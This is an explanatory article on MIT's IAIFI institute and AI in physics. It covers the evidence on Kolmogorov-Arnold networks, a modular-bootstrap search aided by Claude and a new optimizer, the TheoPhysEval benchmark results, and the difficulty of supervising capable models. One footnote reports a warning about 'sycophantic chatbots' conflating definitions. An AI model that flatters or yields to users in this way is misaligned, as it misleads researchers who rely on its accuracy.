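| Formulas, equal computation | 8 | KAN better on 2, ordinary network on 1, otherwise about equal |

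On the formulas, which came from the original KAN paper, KANs kept their advantage only when the comparison ignored the amount of computation used. Yu and colleagues then gave the ordinary networks learnable spline curves at their nodes, and the modified networks matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. The advantage therefore seems to come more from the learnable curves than from their placement on the connections, which is the part of the design that comes from the theorem.

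Yu's team also tested the claim that KANs retain earlier training when they are trained on new data. Liu's team had trained a KAN on five peaks of a curve, one after another, and it still fit the earlier peaks because changing a spline in one place does not change the rest. Yu's team trained networks to recognize handwritten digits in three batches. With 400,000 parameters, the KAN ended with 0% accuracy on the first two batches, while the ordinary network still had 74% and 65%. Liu and colleagues had warned that their own result might not extend to problems with many variables.

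Later comparisons have been mixed, partly because the result depends on how well researchers tune the ordinary network. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) uses both designs to find the lowest energy of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a field. The KAN clearly beat an ordinary network with default settings. After tuning, the gap shrank to less than a ninth of what it had been, and the winner depended on whether the researchers limited training steps or training time. KANs still used their parameters more efficiently in networks with about 400 to 10,000 parameters.

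*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 structured datasets, the opposite of Yu's result for general machine learning. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), ordinary networks were slightly but consistently more accurate, although the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. KANs are therefore worth trying on small scientific problems, but they may not outperform ordinary networks.

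### The inventors' response

In a blog post, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Liu responded to the argument that KANs are just ordinary networks. He accepted that both can represent the same functions but said they could still differ in how easily they train and how readable they are. He also wrote that there is "no free lunch", so if KANs are good at science, they must be bad at something else, and that ordinary networks had already proved effective on images and language. This fits Yu's results fairly well.

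The team also narrowed its claims. In the abstract on IAIFI's research site, Liu and colleagues say that KANs are more accurate and interpretable than ordinary networks, without limiting the claim to particular tasks. A later version limits it to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". When the paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, they conceded in the abstract that KANs are slow to train.

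*KAN 2.0* (2024) had already added nodes that multiply their inputs, so a KAN no longer has to build every product out of squares. It also lets scientists turn a known formula into a KAN and train the network to improve on it.

### Training speed

The first KANs took about ten times as long to train as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. Graphics processors are fastest when they apply one operation to a large block of numbers, but a KAN applies a different curve on every connection. Liu and colleagues considered the slow training an engineering problem and had not tried hard to solve it.

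To speed up Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), researchers have replaced splines with curves that computers can calculate faster, or made groups of connections share a curve. KANs are still slower than ordinary networks, even for the same amount of arithmetic. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) compared a KAN layer with an ordinary layer that needed almost exactly as many operations. The KAN layer took 9.2 times as long on an Apple computer and 5.5 times as long on an Nvidia graphics card. On the Apple computer, automatically optimizing the code reduced the gap to 4.6 times. Closing it would require custom code for the curves, which ordinary networks don't need.

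### Where researchers use KANs now

Most uses are in science and engineering. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) covers work on forecasting satellite traffic, predicting how sand deforms under a load, and estimating the properties of electrolytes.

A more surprising use of KANs is on reprogrammable chips, which suit fast decisions such as those in LHC triggers. Researchers in an early attempt to put KANs on these chips concluded that the networks were impractical there. In *KANELÉ*, Hoang, Gupta and Harris (2025) replaced each curve with a lookup table. An eight-bit input can take only 256 values, so the designers calculate the curve's output for each one in advance. The chip then only has to look up numbers and add them. This made KANs up to 2,700 times faster than in the early attempt.

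On a standard jet-identification test, KANELÉ reached 75.1% accuracy in 8.1 nanoseconds. Its closest rival reached 75.0% in 5.7 nanoseconds but used 70% more lookup tables. On handwritten digits, KANELÉ was less accurate than the best rivals, because a network with 784 inputs fits on the chip only after heavy pruning. Each connection needs its own table, and each extra bit of input doubles the table's size. *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (2026) presents a way to compress the tables. KANELÉ's senior author is IAIFI's Philip Harris, so the institute's members have found a possible use for KANs in their own physics.

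No large language model is publicly known to use KANs. They would most naturally replace the feed-forward layers, which hold many of a model's parameters, but Alves and Vicente note that large production models generally use SwiGLU, a version of the ordinary network, in those layers. They tested KAN layers in models of about 14 million parameters. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, the models with KAN layers and those with ordinary networks all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%.

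In a larger test, with 286 million parameters, the KAN version predicted text worse than the SwiGLU version after the same number of training steps, and processed only about 57% as much text per second. This was a single short run of a model far smaller than commercial ones, so it doesn't rule out KANs, but it gives developers who spend heavily on training little reason to switch.

### Interpretability and data efficiency

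MIT News credits IAIFI's researchers with building physics knowledge into networks to make them more "reliable, interpretable, and data-efficient". KANs best support the claim about interpretability, though only for small problems. But their central idea comes from pure mathematics, and they have no law of physics built in, unlike Shanahan's flows, which incorporate gauge symmetry.

Even on small problems, getting a formula usually takes human judgment. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on simulated electrons in a material whose structure never quite repeats. The KAN was about 99% accurate at telling electrons that spread through the material from those stuck in one place. The true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the electron's energy and α and λ describe the material. After rescaling, the KAN's formula is αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0 with four small extra terms. A physicist might guess the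 correct form from this, but the constant is off by almost 30%. For a harder model of the same kind, the automatically generated formula was a complicated nesting of sines, arctangents and exponentials.

Language models are much harder to interpret. Alves and Vicente extracted all 884,736 curves from a small one and tried to match the most active to six simple functions. With two intervals per curve, 97% matched closely. The share fell to 19% with five intervals and 13% with ten, so the curves were simple largely because having so few intervals limited their complexity. Even if every curve matched perfectly, a reader would have hundreds of thousands of small formulas and no explanation of what they do together.

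The evidence on data efficiency is weaker because most of these experiments counted parameters rather than training examples. A network with few parameters often, but not always, needs less data. In one of the original tests, Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on 1,000 examples while gradually dividing its curves into more intervals. The error on new examples fell until each curve had about 50 intervals, then rose as the network began to overfit. A smaller KAN whose structure exactly matched the target formula did better with the same 1,000 examples.

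## Training physicists in AI, and AI models that do physics

IAIFI counts the people it has trained among its main results. It uses postdoctoral fellowships, a joint doctorate and a summer school to train "centaur scientists", its term for researchers who are expert in both a science and AI.

Thaler was slow to accept AI. According to MIT School of Science's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he met two MIT graduate students in 2017, Patrick Komiske and Eric Metodiev, who were using machine learning to distinguish quarks from gluons. Thaler had designed his own methods for the same problem and doubted that a network could do better. He challenged the students to explain what they meant by quarks and gluons, which nobody can detect in isolation. Their doctoral work changed his mind, and he now describes himself as an "AI curmudgeon" who became an "AI evangelist".

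### Where the fellows went

Each IAIFI fellow has a mentor in physics and another in AI, and can choose projects that span both fields. In his March 2026 talk, Thaler named 15 current and former fellows, whose subjects ranged from neutrinos and string theory to reinforcement learning. They include Albergo and Boyda, who worked on flows for lattice QCD, and Gagliano, who led the analysis of the unusual supernova.

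Eight fellows had finished by June 2026, according to MIT News. Three had faculty positions, and the other five had gone to AI companies or startups. The share in faculty positions was 38%, but with so few fellows, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

Even a precise rate would need a comparison group, because IAIFI chooses fellows who have already done well, and many of them might have become professors without its help. The best group would be applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship in the same years. IAIFI knows who they are and could look up where they work now.

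The moves to industry can count for or against the institute. The NSF's 2019 call required institutes to pass their results on to companies, and a fellow who joins an AI company brings a physicist's training to it. But physics departments then lose people the fellowship was meant to give them, and the public has paid to train staff for companies that could afford to do it themselves. The judgment depends on what these fellows would have done otherwise. Physics gained three years of their work if they would have joined a company anyway, but if the fellowship drew them away from physics, it worked against one of its own aims.

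### The doctorate and the summer school

IAIFI helped MIT create a doctorate in physics, statistics and data science, which has produced 20 graduates since 2021. Thaler told MIT News in March 2026 that about 10% of MIT's physics doctoral students now choose it, and he expects the share to grow. IAIFI members Phil Harris and Isaac Chuang also developed a course on computational data science in physics, which MIT offers on campus and free online.

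The summer school is open to doctoral students from anywhere. In 2026 it received nearly 600 applications for about 100 in-person places, and the institute expected about 300 more people to join online.

These figures are good evidence of demand, which matters for a young field that few departments teach. They don't measure how much the students learned or whether the training changed their research. Students who choose the joint degree were presumably interested in data already, and some would have taken the same statistics courses without it. Past participants strongly recommend the summer school to their peers, but people who apply to a competitive school and get in are likely to think well of it.

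In 2026, MIT's computing college and physics department also held their first joint search for a professor, seeking someone who combines AI and physics. A permanent post is better evidence than an application count that universities value people with both skills, since a department has to give up another hire to fill the post.

### Managing large teams

Marisa LaFleur co-wrote the white paper *Project Managers Facilitate Interdisciplinary Collaboration in AI Research* (Dalmeijer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), which argues that project managers can speed up research by improving communication, making operations more efficient and building relationships between fields. The paper recommends that funders and universities make project management part of large research teams. According to ACTION, another of the institutes, the managers developed the paper over two years of meetings.

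The managers know the work well, but they are judging the value of their own jobs. The NSF required every institute to hire a managing director or project manager, so the program has no institute without one for comparison. The paper is therefore more useful as advice on managing such a team than as proof that managers improve the science.

### Thaler's search for new field theories

During his sabbatical, Thaler tried centaur science on a problem outside his specialty. He wanted to find new two-dimensional conformal field theories, which are quantum theories that look the same at every scale. These theories describe thin magnets at the temperature where magnetism disappears, and are central to string theory. Each has a central charge c, a rough measure of how many independent ways it can fluctuate. Physicists have cataloged the theories with c below 1 but have no confirmed example with c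 between 1 and 8/7 (about 1.14).

Thaler first asked Anthropic's model Claude a research question about these theories. The answer led back to work that Fateev and Zamolodchikov published in 1985. "Only four decades too late," Thaler wrote on his slide. The 1985 work introduced the family of theories that includes the one at 8/7, the upper edge of the empty range.

He then turned to numerical optimization with three other physicists. They published the results in April 2026 as *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap* (Benjamin, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). A theory of this kind has an infinite list of operators, each with a dimension Δ, a spin and a whole number of copies. From the list and c, physicists can calculate a quantity called the partition function, Z(τ), for the theory on a doughnut-shaped surface, or torus. The complex number τ describes the torus's shape. Exchanging the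 two directions around the torus turns τ into −1/τ but leaves the surface the same, so every genuine theory must satisfy

Z(τ) = Z(−1/τ).

This condition is called modular invariance. The team fixed c, started from a guessed list of operators, and had a computer adjust their dimensions. The obvious loss is the average of (Z(τ) − Z(−1/τ))² over many values of τ, which is zero for an exact solution.

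### Adding uncertainties to the loss

Minimizing this loss gave unstable and unphysical results. A computer can only handle a finite list, so the team kept only operators with dimensions below 4. This cutoff makes even a genuine theory fail the test slightly, by an amount that depends strongly on τ. For one known theory, the terms in the loss differed by up to 20 orders of magnitude, so the largest terms dominated. Nobody could say how small the loss had to be for a candidate to be convincing.

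The team solved this the way an experimental physicist would, by dividing each error by its expected size:

L = average of [(Z(τ) − Z(−1/τ)) / σ(τ)]².

Here σ(τ) estimates the error from cutting off the list. Suppose the two sides differ by 10⁻³ at one value of τ, where the cutoff explains an error of 10⁻³, and by 10⁻⁹ at another, where it explains only 10⁻¹¹. The simple loss contains terms of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸, so the second has almost no effect, even though it is the more serious failure. In the new loss, the terms are 1 and 10,000. A loss of about 1 now means that a candidate passes the test as well as a known theory with the same cutoff. The team checked this on five known theories, and all five had losses near 1.

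To estimate σ, the researchers took a well-understood theory with c = 1, deformed it to have the value of c they wanted, and calculated the effect of cutting off its operators. They thank Claude Opus 4.1 for discussions that led to this idea. Thaler said Claude had helped him find connections in the literature.

### Why gradient descent failed

Ordinary gradient descent still failed with the better loss because the landscape was extremely steep in some directions and almost flat in others. A simple example is the loss (1000*a*)² + *b*². The step size must be tiny or *a* will overshoot. With a step size that brings *a* to zero in one step, *b* shrinks by only a millionth per step and takes about 690,000 steps to halve.

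Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Sven*, describe the optimizer that Thaler and three collaborators developed partly in response to this problem. Gradient descent adds all the errors into one number before deciding where to move. Sven keeps them separate in a list R and uses a matrix M to record how each error changes with each parameter. It then looks for the smallest change that would bring all the errors as close to zero as possible:

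δ = −ηM⁺R.

M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M, which acts as an inverse even when M has no exact one. In the example, Sven with η = 1 brings both a and b to zero in a single step. In practice, Sven keeps only the most important directions, because the others are mostly noise.

At c = 1.09, Sven reached the target in about 150 steps when following up to 16 directions at once. Gradient descent stalled far above the target even with ten times as many steps. With only one direction, Sven did worse than gradient descent.

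The team found candidates at five values of c between 1.05 and 1.13, with losses from about 0.4 to 2.2. They then tried 150 combinations of c and the spectral gap, which is the lowest dimension of any operator apart from the vacuum. Good candidates covered much of the range, but none appeared for c below about 1.06 with gaps between 0.3 and 0.5. The established limit, c/6 + 1/3, allows gaps up to about 0.5 there. When the researchers let the number of copies take fractional values, solutions filled the empty region, so requiring whole numbers probably excludes them.

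Benjamin and colleagues present their results only as candidate theories. Every genuine theory must be modular invariant, but some lists of operators that belong to no theory are too. Some candidates might disappear if the list of operators were longer, and a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

The project is a good example of centaur science, although it used no neural network. Its AI was an optimization approach borrowed from machine learning and a chatbot that helped with one important step. The physicists chose the problem, insisted on error estimates and caught the chatbot's mistakes. In a footnote, they warn of possible confusion, "especially for sycophantic chatbots", between two conflicting definitions of the symbol q.

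Thaler was the only one of the four authors to list IAIFI as an affiliation, but Sven has closer ties to the institute because its first two authors, Samuel Bright-Thonney and Thomas Harvey, are IAIFI fellows. On small tests, including a small language model, Sven performed about as well as Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks. It uses somewhat more memory than Adam, and its inventors have not yet tried it on large models.

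### General models on research problems

Thaler needed Claude for only one step, but by October 2026 general models could carry out entire research calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics. A world expert without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The problems require applying known techniques to new cases. Their answers are new and occasionally publishable, but not important discoveries.

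In one problem, the model must calculate the Page time, the time when information begins to escape from a black hole, for a setup in four dimensions. It has to find a paper that treats the five-dimensional case, adapt the equations, and write a program that solves them without failing at the endpoints. Suvrat Raju, an author of the earlier paper, took about a day to solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues estimate that only a few other physicists had the necessary physics and numerical skills, and that they would have needed several days.

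The researchers gave five AI agents the problems without hints. Each agent was a language model with software that let it run programs. It could also search the web in the realistic test, but not in the isolated one. Each agent had eight hours for most problems. The researchers asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess and compared them with the experts' solutions.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
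|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list prices |

Web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. The weaker models often copied formulas without adapting them. On the Page time problem, for example, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

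The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right each time. Astra failed only one problem, which no model solved. The task was to work backward from a curve to the equation that produced it, and the question involved some wordplay.

The test has limits. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some experts had used AI to prepare their solutions, so a few answers could have leaked to the companies that train the models. The researchers also graded only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), a 106-problem test, notes that a correct number doesn't prove the argument behind it is valid, and reports that models' remaining failures include missing arguments as well as faulty algebra.

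Other tests support the main result. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports, based on 75 problems at the level of advanced graduate study or easy research, that general models can solve challenging problems in quantum field theory. Low scores on older tests may partly reflect bad grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when physicists led by a group at Yale regraded answers, they found faulty evaluations, and models scored close to the maximum on leading tests.

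These results weaken one argument for centaur scientists. Solving the Page time problem used to take someone who knew both gravity and numerical computing, and an agent now supplies both for a few dollars. A physicist who only wants to apply existing software to a known kind of problem has much less reason to spend years learning AI. Sven is different because Thaler and his collaborators had to recognize that the standard method was failing and invent another.

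### The Navier–Stokes proof

Chandra and colleagues wrote that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They contrasted this with mathematics, where AI agents had solved important open problems. One was the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. The company also released a formal version that a computer can check.

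The result is mathematical, though the equations come from physics. They treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, while a real fluid is made of molecules, so a blowup in the equations doesn't mean that water or air would behave the same way.

The proof is a major result, but it settled a question that people had posed precisely long before. Chandra and colleagues point out that most of physics is the earlier work of building a theory, deciding what to ask of it, and turning the question into a calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. Agents also tend to propose new problems full of details that people find dull. The researchers admit that they could not measure these weaknesses and that other physicists may have found otherwise.

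### Supervising a model

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and IAIFI member, has handed more work to a model than Thaler has. In January 2026, he released a paper on the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. Three outgoing particles can produce a value of at most 3/4, and higher values need a fourth. At that boundary the usual approximations fail, and physicists must add up an infinite series of large terms. According to the abstract, which Thaler showed in his talk, Claude Opus 4.5 did all the calculations, the numerical analysis and the writing "under physicist supervision". Schwartz is the only author, and the title page lists Claude as an AI research assistant.

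The calculation resembles the problems in *TheoPhysEval* because physicists had already studied the same effect in two similar quantities. It is good evidence that a model can do the technical work of a paper when an expert chooses the topic and checks the results, but it doesn't show that someone who couldn't have done the calculation could supervise the model.

Supervision gets harder as models improve. The experts in the October test had worked out their own problems, and Astra still found errors they had missed, so a physicist who disagrees with such a model can no longer assume that the model is wrong. In his talk, Thaler listed three ways to trust a result without trusting the system that produced it: exactness guarantees like those in lattice sampling, statistical tests, and direct checking with symbolic software. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the third, because a computer can check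 its formal version. Computers can check few physics results this completely, and even when they can, a person has to confirm that the formal theorem matches what physicists mean.

Mishra-Sharma, who arranged Thaler's access to Claude, also worked with Thaler and another colleague to adapt CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, to physics. They trained it further on Hubble telescope images paired with the proposals astronomers had written to obtain them. Astronomers can use the adapted model to search the images in plain English. In one example, the original CLIP labeled a picture from a survey of Supernova 1987A a "gravitational lens", while the adapted version labeled it a "supernova remnant". This is a single example chosen for a talk, so it is weak evidence of how well the adapted model works. The project needed people who both understood the proposals and knew how to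 train the model.

### How much of physics the models will do

Thaler thinks physicists should use AI as fully as they can while "insisting on scientific rigor and robustness". He said his own search couldn't have got so far without both machine-learning methods and physics. In November 2020 he predicted that within five to ten years he would want to give a computer the data and a rough set of tools and have it find an equation, short enough to fit on a T-shirt, to replace the Standard Model. As of 2026, no model has done that.

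Tess Smidt, an MIT computer scientist on IAIFI's steering committee, is more skeptical of automation. In *Physics Is Different*, Smidt (2026) argues that AI will not "solve" physics because the field has no single kind of data, equipment or standard of evidence. Her best examples come from experiments. Aframe's developers had to design its inputs, network, loss and training specifically for LIGO. At the LHC, physicists trust automated decisions because they have spent decades building ways to check them. Smidt thinks the most useful tools will strengthen human judgment. The goal, according to the abstract of her talk *Context, Culture, and Craft in Effective AI for Physics*, is to "extend how we reason" about physics.

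Her argument is strong for experiments, where a model still needs access to an instrument and somebody has to understand that instrument's faults, but it is weaker for theory. *TheoPhysEval* tested ordinary commercial agents, and the best one solved problems in all 11 areas without being specially designed for any of them.

Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, draws a similar line in her own work. She is helping to write a policy statement on AI in physics but has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). But her experiment at Fermilab, which looks for muons turning into electrons, will use AI to adjust its many settings. It is one of 278 projects the Department of Energy chose for the Genesis Mission in July 2026.

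Some physicists have argued that language models lack originality. At a physics meeting covered by APS News (2026), Google's Matthew Ginsberg told the audience that they did their best work when they departed from the consensus, which language models were "completely incapable" of doing. Astra's corrections are a small counterexample, because they contradicted the specialists who had set the problems and were correct. But finding an error in a calculation is a much smaller departure from the consensus than rejecting an accepted theory.

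Other physicists expect models to take over much more. Matt von Hippel, who used to calculate the outcomes of particle collisions, joked on his blog, 4gravitons, that AI progress only counted when it reached his old field, and the next month he wrote that it had. In September 2026 he published an article for Anthropic titled "Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops". A loop is one level of quantum correction to such a calculation. He thinks that even if AI causes no wider disaster, many researchers may face "quieter, more personal AI apocalypses" as models learn to do the work these researchers built their lives around.

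The evidence so far supports von Hippel on calculation and Thaler on choosing and checking problems, but this may change. Chandra and colleagues say that agents could soon become excellent at independent research, though this would require more than skill at solving problems.

AI is already affecting how physicists are trained. Supervisors used to give new students problems like those in *TheoPhysEval*, which taught them the literature and techniques and sometimes led to a first paper. Chandra and colleagues say such problems are no longer suitable for beginners unless everyone understands they are for practice. IAIFI's fellows learned to judge calculations by doing many of them before models could. Students now starting the joint doctorate will have to learn that judgment when an agent can produce the answer for about $2.
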